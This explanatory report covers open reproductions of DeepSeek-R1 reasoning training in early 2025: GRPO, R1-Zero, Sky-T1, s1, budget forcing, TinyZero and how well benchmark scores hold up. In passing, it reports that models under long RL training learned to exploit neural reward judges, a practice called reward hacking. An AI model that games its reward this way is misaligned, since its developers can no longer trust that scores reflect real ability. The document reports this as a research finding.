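# Open reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning training, January to March 2025

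## What DeepSeek-R1 disclosed and what it withheld

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, a large language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and anyone could download it for free. On tests of mathematics and programming, it scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier. DeepSeek described its training method in a report but did not release the training data or code.

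Between January and March 2025, several small teams built reasoning models, some for tens or hundreds of dollars. Each started from a model that others had trained and released for free. The TinyZero and Open-R1 projects set out to repeat DeepSeek's method. Sky-T1, which came out about ten days before R1, and s1 were instead made by fine-tuning a model on another model's written reasoning.

### o1, the model to match

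Unlike an ordinary chat model, which starts its answer immediately, a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it may try an approach, check a step and start again. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation, so a long trace takes a lot of it. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a model uses while answering, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

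OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024 with two graphs. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose steadily with the amount of training in one graph and with the computation used per answer in the other. Both graphs had a logarithmic scale, so each further gain took a multiple of the previous effort. With a single attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of them, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. When OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, o1 reached 83%. OpenAI did not release that model to the public that day, but it did release an early version, o1-preview, which scored 44.6%.

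AIME 2024 is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong US school students. It has only 30 problems, so each one changes a score by 3.3 percentage points. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. All three benchmarks have since become too easy for newer models, and OpenAI already considered the MATH problems too easy to separate the best models in 2024. The scores are still useful for comparing models from early 2025.

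OpenAI disclosed very little about its method. It said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its reasoning productively, but gave no details of the algorithm or the data. It also hid the raw traces from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor unaltered traces for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". The last reason makes sense because another developer can do a lot with a few thousand good traces.

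### Imitation, and trial and error

Developers had two main ways to turn a language model into a reasoning model. Both started from a trained model, often a base model that had learned only to predict text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked answers. For example, the developer shows the model the question "What is 17 × 6?" with a worked answer ending in 102, and adjusts the model's parameters to make this answer more probable. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replications, describes SFT as minimising the average of −log π(c | q), where π(c | q) is the probability the model gives to the worked answer c given the question q.

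Distillation here means SFT on examples written by a stronger model. For example, a large model (the teacher) writes out the working for 17 × 6, and a smaller one (the student) learns to reproduce it.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL) needs no worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at a question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in the correct answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more probable. This only works where a program can check the result, which is why mathematics and programming came first. It also takes far more computation than training a model to imitate worked solutions, because the model must generate all the text it learns from.

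### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek's first experiment used only RL. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human examples because they suspected it would narrow the model's search for good strategies. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

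The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following the format. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran code submissions against test cases. The team excluded mathematical proofs, whose correctness was hard to determine. They also chose not to use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses during long RL training, a problem known as reward hacking.

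The algorithm that turns rewards into learning is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in earlier work. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is right and only correctness counts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers, in proportion to these numbers. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have gotten +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an unusual result affects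 the model more than a common one.

To keep updates small, GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that network would need. In a test on MATH problems, Guo and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's advantages were mostly lower memory and computing needs and convenience.

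With this formula, the model also learns nothing from a question when all the answers in a group are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* that the method needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time. DeepSeek's early trials support his point. RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the team saw real progress only after moving to models with 32 billion or more.

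The method raised V3-Base's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The reasoning traces also grew longer, although length was not rewarded. Partway through training, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the traces. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment", but later tests found similar self-correction in base models before any RL.

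It is harder to say how much of this came from RL and how much from the base model. V3-Base was trained on a lot of worked mathematics, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, Guo and colleagues applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had published before o1 existed. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. This is decent evidence that RL adds something even when the base model cannot have been trained on a reasoning model's traces. It doesn't show that the traces are a faithful record of how the model finds its answers, because the reward covers every token of a successful attempt, including the dead ends, as Kambhampati told Science News.

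### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within one trace, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, starting again from V3-Base:

1. **First fine-tuning.** The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's traces, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a conversational first person. They fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
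2. **First RL stage.** This followed the R1-Zero procedure, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. The extra reward cost a little accuracy on code, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of legibility.
3. **Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples.** The model from stage 2 wrote several answers to each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and the like, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned that on the whole collection.
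4. **Second RL stage.** For 1,700 steps the model trained on a mixture of tasks. Rewards from neural networks that rated helpfulness and harmlessness entered only in the last 400, because longer exposure led to reward hacking.

The team tested the model after each stage. IFEval, in the last column, measures how well a model follows explicit instructions about the format of its answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
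|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's ability in contest mathematics, and it scored higher on GPQA Diamond. R1's four training stages mainly made the model's output easier to read and the model easier to direct. The simpler R1-Zero recipe was therefore the one to copy for anyone who wanted to reproduce only the reasoning.

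OpenAI reported that the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, 96.4% on MATH-500 and 75.7% on GPQA Diamond. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, and the two models' AIME 2024 scores differed by less than a fifth of one problem. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, found o1 ahead on six of the 11 benchmarks with scores for both models. R1's training data might have included old contest problems, so the 2025 AIME was a fairer test. On that exam, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

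### The distilled models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. These had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and received no RL. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6% on AIME 2024. The smallest model scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's result.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0%, about 25 points below the version trained on a strong teacher's traces. Training on traces also took a small fraction of the computation, not counting what was used to make the teacher. Epoch AI concluded that a limited amount of fine-tuning on traces turns a base model into a competent reasoner, which would explain why a company like OpenAI keeps its traces secret.

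### What the training cost

In January 2025, DeepSeek did not disclose what R1 cost. Epoch AI estimated around $1 million, but had to guess how many answers the model wrote per training step. It assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each and named this as the largest uncertainty in its estimate. DeepSeek actually used 32 questions with 16 answers each.

DeepSeek's own figures for training compute came out in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Producing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The total was roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

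Training the base model, V3, was an additional cost. Epoch AI calculated that it took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about $5.3 million at the same rental rate, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost at about $6 million. By these figures, the reasoning training took about one-eighteenth as many GPU-hours as the base model. Neither sum includes salaries or experiments, which included early runs on small models and two approaches the team abandoned, rewarding individual reasoning steps and adapting the tree search used in game-playing programs.

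### Open weights, closed data

In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "fully open-source". It published the weights (model parameters) of R1 and the six distilled models under the MIT License, which permits commercial use, and explicitly allowed others to train their own models on R1's outputs. It also published R1-Zero's weights.

Five days later Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, objected that DeepSeek's models were at best "open weights". Anyone can run an open-weights model and train it further, but rebuilding it or finding out what went into it requires the training data and code, which a fully open model includes. Fortune (2025) likewise noted that DeepSeek had outlined its recipe without releasing the datasets. The later, much longer version of the paper announces the release of the fine-tuning and RL data, but has "xxx" where the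 address should be. Without the data, outsiders could not settle whether R1's reasoning training had used OpenAI's outputs, which DeepSeek denied.

Hugging Face's project diary, *Open-R1*, listed the missing pieces as the training pipeline and the synthetic data, meaning the examples that DeepSeek's models had written. How much a team had to replace depended on whether it used distillation or RL. Distillation required good questions and a teacher model to answer them, and R1 could now be that teacher. RL required questions with checkable answers, a program to grade responses, working training code, and settings such as the number of answers per question. Zhang and colleagues also list these settings among the things DeepSeek had not released. Both methods also required a smaller starting model than V3-Base, which was free to download but so large that DeepSeek's instructions for just running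 a model of that size are written for 16 H800 chips.

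## Sky-T1 and s1: fine-tuning on another model's reasoning

Other teams could distil a reasoning model before R1 came out, even though OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces. Alibaba's open-weights QwQ-32B-Preview output its full reasoning and performed about as well as o1-preview.

### Sky-T1: 17,000 traces from QwQ

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1-32B-Preview around 9 January 2025, along with its data and code. According to *Sky-T1*, the post announcing the model, the team used QwQ to generate reasoning traces for problems with known solutions: about 10,000 in mathematics, 5,000 in programming and 1,000 in science and puzzles. The team compared the mathematical answers with the known ones, ran the programs against test cases, and discarded traces with wrong results.

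GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the traces in a uniform layout. QwQ sometimes put its program in the middle of an answer, where a checker that looked only at the last block of code would miss it. That checker marked about 25% of QwQ's answers to one set of programming problems as correct before the rewriting and more than 90% afterward.

The finished set had 17,000 examples. NovaSky used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters that already followed instructions but did not reason at length. Training took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which the team priced at about $450. It reported these scores, in which LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems:

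| Benchmark (%) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Sky-T1 | QwQ (teacher) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 54.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 75.2 |

NovaSky described Sky-T1 as on par with o1-preview. That is fair for mathematics and most of the programming, though Sky-T1 led on AIME by only one problem, 13 to 12, and OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview, 44.6%, would put o1-preview ahead. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 was 18 points behind. Very little of its training data was about science, and these questions also depend on knowledge that a student model is unlikely to learn from traces about contest mathematics.

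NovaSky also reported that models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often repeated themselves. One 14-billion-parameter model went from 42.6% to 46.3% on LiveCodeBench. In another early run, training on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems raised the 32-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME, the same score as the final model. Adding programming examples lowered this to 36.7%, and a new mixture with harder problems of both kinds brought it back to 43.3%. The team suggested that mathematics and programming call for different styles of reasoning, but the drop was only two problems out of 30.

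### s1: from 59,029 questions to 1,000

How few examples would do? Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions took up this question in a paper they posted on 31 January 2025. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics contests and science exams, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a trace and an answer for each. They then cut the collection down by three criteria:

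1. **Quality.** They removed questions on which the connection to Gemini had failed, then examples with formatting faults such as references to missing images. This left 51,581.
2. **Difficulty.** Two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, tried each question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts. The team dropped every question that either Qwen model got right, which left 24,496.
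3. **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions by subject. The team repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with long traces, until it had 1,000 examples from 50 subjects.

The resulting dataset, s1K, is mostly mathematics and science, with some unusual material such as 15 cryptic crossword clues. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on it took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

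Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on four other sets to test whether the selection mattered. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each set's difference from s1K on AIME 2024, in percentage points. If the interval includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant.

| Training set | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | AIME difference from s1K |
|---|---|---|---|
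| s1K | 50.0 | 57.6 | |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 52.0 | −26.7 to −3.3 |
| 1,000 for diversity only | 26.7 | 54.6 | −40.0 to −10.0 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 59.6 | −36.7 to 0.0 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 58.1 | −13.3 to 20.0 |

Training on the full collection took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for s1K, but the results were not clearly better. The confidence interval allows for an advantage of up to 20 points, however, so the experiment does not show that the other 58,000 examples were useless. The paper also claims that random selection did much worse on every benchmark. The data support this for AIME, but on GPQA Diamond all four confidence intervals include zero.

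The finished model, s1-32B, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH-500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Its teacher, a Gemini model, scored 60.0% on AIME when the team typed the 30 problems into Gemini's web page by hand. The team's headline claim was that s1-32B beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. That is a relative difference. o1-preview scored 44.6% on AIME, so the gap was 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview was ahead by about 14 points.

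The choice of teacher probably mattered too. Another team trained Bespoke-32B on 17,000 traces from R1, and it scored 63.3% on AIME, compared with 43.3% for Sky-T1, which was trained on 17,000 traces from QwQ. The s1 team soon used R1 to generate new traces for the same 1,000 questions and retrained on them, producing s1.1, which was somewhat stronger than the original.

### Budget forcing

The s1 paper also introduced budget forcing, a way to control the length of a model's reasoning. A reasoning model ends its trace with a special marker and then writes its answer. Budget forcing interferes with this marker while the model is running and needs no further training.

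To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker once the trace reaches a set length, so the model must answer with what it has. To prolong it, the program blocks the marker when the model is about to write it and adds the word "Wait" to the trace instead. In the paper's example, the model is asked how many r's are in "raspberry". It goes through the word, counts 2 and starts to end its reasoning. The program adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question and corrects its answer to 3. Willison noted in *S1*, on his weblog, that Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier.

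Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with simpler ways of limiting the length of the model's reasoning. When they stated a maximum number of tokens in the prompt, the model kept to it in only 40% of cases because it could not count its own tokens. When they set a number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. They also drew answers at random until one was short enough, but with this method accuracy fell as the limit rose. They suggest that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain more mistakes and backtracking.

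None of these alternatives got above 40% on AIME, while budget forcing reached 56.7%. Without it, s1-32B scored 50.0%, so the gain was two problems out of 30. The benefit levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The evidence that the choice of word matters is even weaker. With two extensions, "Wait" scored 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word, which all scored 50.0%.

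The s1 paper presented its graph of accuracy against thinking time as the first reproduction of the scaling curve OpenAI had shown for o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argued that the resemblance was superficial because most of the curve came from cutting the reasoning short. Any model does worse when it has to answer before it has finished reasoning, and Wu found the same rising curve in models that had not been trained on reasoning traces, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. R1-Zero, by contrast, had reached higher accuracy than ever before as its traces grew longer.

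Wu also found that s1's accuracy rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. With four other models, 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same after each added "Wait". Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 15.6% after two additions, while a distilled R1 model's stayed at 77.8%. A user who does not know the correct answer also cannot tell when to stop adding the word.

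*Budget Internalization* (2026) found a similar result with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. It added "Wait" up to four times to the model's traces, with a limit of about 64,000 tokens. The model wrote roughly 2,600 more tokens per problem, but its accuracy had already levelled off at 16,000 tokens on AIME and GPQA Diamond and at 32,000 on LiveCodeBench. Budget forcing is useful for capping the number of tokens in an answer, but there is little evidence that it makes a model more capable.

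### What the two models cost

Sky-T1 used 8 GPUs for 19 hours, or 152 GPU-hours, so its $450 cost implies a price of $2.96 per GPU-hour. At that rate, s1's 7 GPU-hours cost about $20. Niklas Muennighoff, s1's first author, gave the same estimate to the news site TechCrunch (Bailey, 2025, *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model*).

A lower figure of $6 also circulated, and Willison repeated it. It implies a price of about 87 cents per GPU-hour. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, reported that the price of renting an H100 had dropped from $8 an hour to just under $2 on several resale markets, but even at $2, the run would have cost $14.

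All these sums cover only the final training run. For Sky-T1, they leave out the computation QwQ needed to write the traces, including those NovaSky discarded, as well as the fees for GPT-4o-mini and the earlier runs on smaller models and other mixtures. For s1, they leave out 59,029 answers from Gemini, two Qwen models' attempts at more than 50,000 questions, and Claude's grading. They also leave out the comparison run on the full collection, which would have cost about $1,170 at Sky-T1's rate, 56 times as much as the run that produced s1. None of the sums includes what Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen2.5 on trillions of tokens. The $20 is a fair price for repeating s1's final training run with the finished dataset, which anyone can download, but not for developing s1 from scratch.

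### How the scores held up

Many of the comparisons above depend on a difference of one or two AIME problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such scores vary by chance. They ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices a model makes while generating text. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 5 to 15 percentage points, and was largest on AIME 2024 and another small contest set. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

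Reported scores for the starting model also differ. NovaSky measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 16.7% on AIME 2024, the s1 team at 26.7%, and Wu, averaging several runs, at 13.3%. Because scores for the same model vary this much, Sky-T1's one-problem lead over o1-preview does not show which is better, and budget forcing's two-problem gain could be luck. The main gains from fine-tuning are less likely to be luck, since Sky-T1 solved eight more problems than its starting model, and s1 solved seven more even without budget forcing.

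Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-tested models under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on AIME. They included a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 and other models fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, but not s1-32B. The 2025 AIME took place after the s1 team had collected its questions, so s1.1's training data could not have included it.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
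|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 12.3 | 7.3 | 38.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 51.9 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 55.6 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 53.0 | 41.0 | 46.9 |

The gains from fine-tuning on another model's reasoning were real and carried over to the 2025 AIME, which was not true of many models trained with RL. One of those, LIMR, scored ten points above its base model on the 2024 AIME but slightly below it on the 2025 one. Fine-tuning could also lead to overfitting. OpenThinker2 did worse than its predecessor on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems, and on two other benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its makers had selected training data to suit the benchmarks they reported.

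The table also supports a different explanation of NovaSky's trouble with small models. A 7-billion-parameter model could learn to reason from traces, but it seems to have needed far more than the 17,000 NovaSky had collected.

### Does fine-tuning only activate an existing ability?

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesized that 1,000 examples had such a large effect because the base model had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning, so it had the ability and fine-tuning merely activated it. *LIMO* (2025) made a similar case with 817 examples and the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

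The best argument for this hypothesis is that seven GPU-hours of training on 1,000 worked answers is unlikely to teach a model much new mathematics. The hypothesis would also explain why NovaSky's training improved a 32-billion-parameter model so much more than smaller ones, which presumably had less to activate.

If the ability is there, though, it is hard to bring out by other means. The s1 team took the most common of up to 64 answers from the untuned model, but this still scored below s1-32B. Wu's experiments show that adding "Wait" to the untuned model's answers also does little. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples chosen only for diversity left the model at 26.7% on AIME, the same score the s1 team measured before fine-tuning, which suggests that not just any set of long traces will bring out the ability.

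A more direct test is to give both models several attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If fine-tuning only makes a model more likely to find answers it could already reach, the untuned model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 instead extended its lead over the untuned model, from 5.7 points with one attempt to 10.9 with five and 13.5 with ten. On AIME 2025 the lead barely changed, from 11.9 points with one attempt to 10.4 with ten. Ten attempts are too few to rule out that the untuned model would eventually catch up, but these results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only improved reliability.

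The gains from more data are also hard to explain if fine-tuning only activates an ability the model already has. In *OpenThoughts*, the project behind the OpenThinker models, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that performance kept improving as they expanded the training set from about 1,000 examples to 1.2 million. Training on a thousand well-chosen traces can make a capable model start reasoning at length, which may well be activation. But it did not make s1-32B as good as DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 examples.

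## TinyZero and Open-R1: repeating DeepSeek's own method

Unlike Sky-T1 and s1, TinyZero used RL alone, as R1-Zero had. Open-R1 set out to rebuild DeepSeek's whole pipeline, including the missing data.

### TinyZero: a number game for under $30

Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, set up TinyZero's code repository on 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, and announced the first results three days later. By 1 February the repository had 5,166 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

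*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. For example, given 19, 36, 55 and 7, the target 65 can be reached with 55 + 36 − 7 − 19.

The game suits RL because a program can generate any number of puzzles and check an answer instantly. Oumi (2025), an open-source training library, includes a slightly modified copy of TinyZero's scoring program. It works in three steps:

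1. It looks for an expression between the answer tags on the last line of the model's output. If there is none, the reward is 0.
2. It checks that the expression uses each of the given numbers exactly once.
3. It calculates the result and compares it with the target.

An expression that passes both checks earns 1.0, and one that fails either still earns 0.1 for its format. For example, 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 earns 1.0. 36 + 36 − 7 also equals 65 but earns only 0.1, because it uses 36 twice and leaves out 19 and 55. The 0.1 gives a model something to learn from before it can solve any puzzles. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) lists these reward values for its runs of TinyZero's code, and PyTorch's RL library has the same defaults. Oumi's copy sets the format reward to 0.

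Training the 3-billion-parameter model took two GPUs and cost less than $30, which buys about ten GPU-hours at $3 each. In the thread announcing the project, Pan also described several variations:

- **Size.** The model with 0.5 billion parameters guessed an answer and stopped. Models with 1.5 billion or more learned to try a combination, check it and revise it.
- **Starting point.** Instruct models learned faster than base models but ended at about the same score.
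- **Algorithm.** PPO, GRPO and a third method, PRIME, all worked. The team had not tuned them well enough to rank them.
- **Task.** When the task was multiplication, the model learned to split a problem into parts, as in 23 × 47 = 23 × 40 + 23 × 7, rather than to search.

Pan cautioned that the team had validated the method only on Countdown, not on general reasoning. TinyZero therefore has no AIME score to compare with R1's, but it showed that the learning process DeepSeek had described could be seen in a very small model, at a price a student could afford.

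### Larger runs on real mathematics

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published a more ambitious reproduction on 25 January. They had done much of the work before R1's release and had independently arrived at a similar method, using PPO. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on extra mathematics, and ran RL on 8,000 competition problems. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Fine-tuning the same base model on solutions to the same problems lowered the average to 26.5%, so the gain did not come simply from seeing the problems.

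Other teams followed in February and March. DeepScaleR applied RL to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model and raised its AIME 2024 score from about 29% to 43%, using about 3,800 GPU-hours. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both trained Qwen's 32-billion-parameter base model with RL alone and scored slightly above the 47.0% that DeepSeek had reported for the same experiment, with DAPO reaching 50%.

### What the base model has to bring

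Nearly all of these projects used Qwen models. To find out whether this mattered, Gandhi and colleagues ran TinyZero's code on two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Each trained for 250 steps of PPO, with four attempts per puzzle. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama.

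The team used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviors in the models' output: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Even before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. The team then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to show these behaviors, and repeated the RL. This time Llama matched or beat Qwen. Traces with the same behaviors but wrong answers worked equally well. Traces of similar length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so length alone did not help.

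This is good evidence that the habits caused the difference, because the result changed when the researchers added them. It covers only one game and two small models, but a second experiment used more general data. The team trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, rewritten by a larger Qwen model and selected for the same habits. After RL, this version also matched Qwen. Training on a control set without the habits, rewritten by the same model, brought little improvement. A lack of such habits may also be why TinyZero's smallest model never got beyond guessing.

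### The "aha moment" and the growing traces

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL had produced R1-Zero's "aha moment". They gave its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 MATH questions and searched the answers for self-correction, using a list of keywords and GPT-4o-mini as a cross-check. The base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking".

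R1-Zero corrected itself more often, so RL did strengthen the habit, but it was less clear that self-correction helped. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each question on which it sometimes corrected itself. On nearly half of these questions, answers with self-correction were no more accurate than answers without it.

They also found a flaw in GRPO that can make traces needlessly long. The algorithm divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, it favours short ones.

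Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes this division. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that step gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not fall. Several popular implementations of PPO had the same length flaw, including veRL, the library TinyZero was built on.

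The flaw is unlikely to explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's traces, because it should have made correct answers shorter. Liu and colleagues found that both correct and wrong answers were about eight times as long as the base model's. Correct answers averaged 4,970 characters, up from 620, and wrong answers averaged about 8,200, up from 1,040. Part of the increase probably reflects harder questions that only R1-Zero could answer.

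The measured gain from RL also depends on how the starting model is tested. Researchers usually put each question inside a template, a fixed wording that tells the model how to respond. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5% on five benchmarks with its standard template and 38.2% with none. The Hong Kong team's model scored 46.6% on the same benchmarks, a gain of about 20 points over the first score or 8 over the second. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained the Qwen base models on questions joined to their answers, which would make them less like pure base models. The group's RL recipe raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 51.4% in 27 hours on eight A100 chips, or 216 GPU-hours.

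### Better odds or new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. As in the test of s1.1, they used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, but they allowed hundreds of attempts instead of ten. A model with probability p of solving a problem in one attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 72% over 128 attempts.

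If a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%, the average score for a single attempt rises from 20.5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solves an average of 86% of the two problems and the trained model only 50%.

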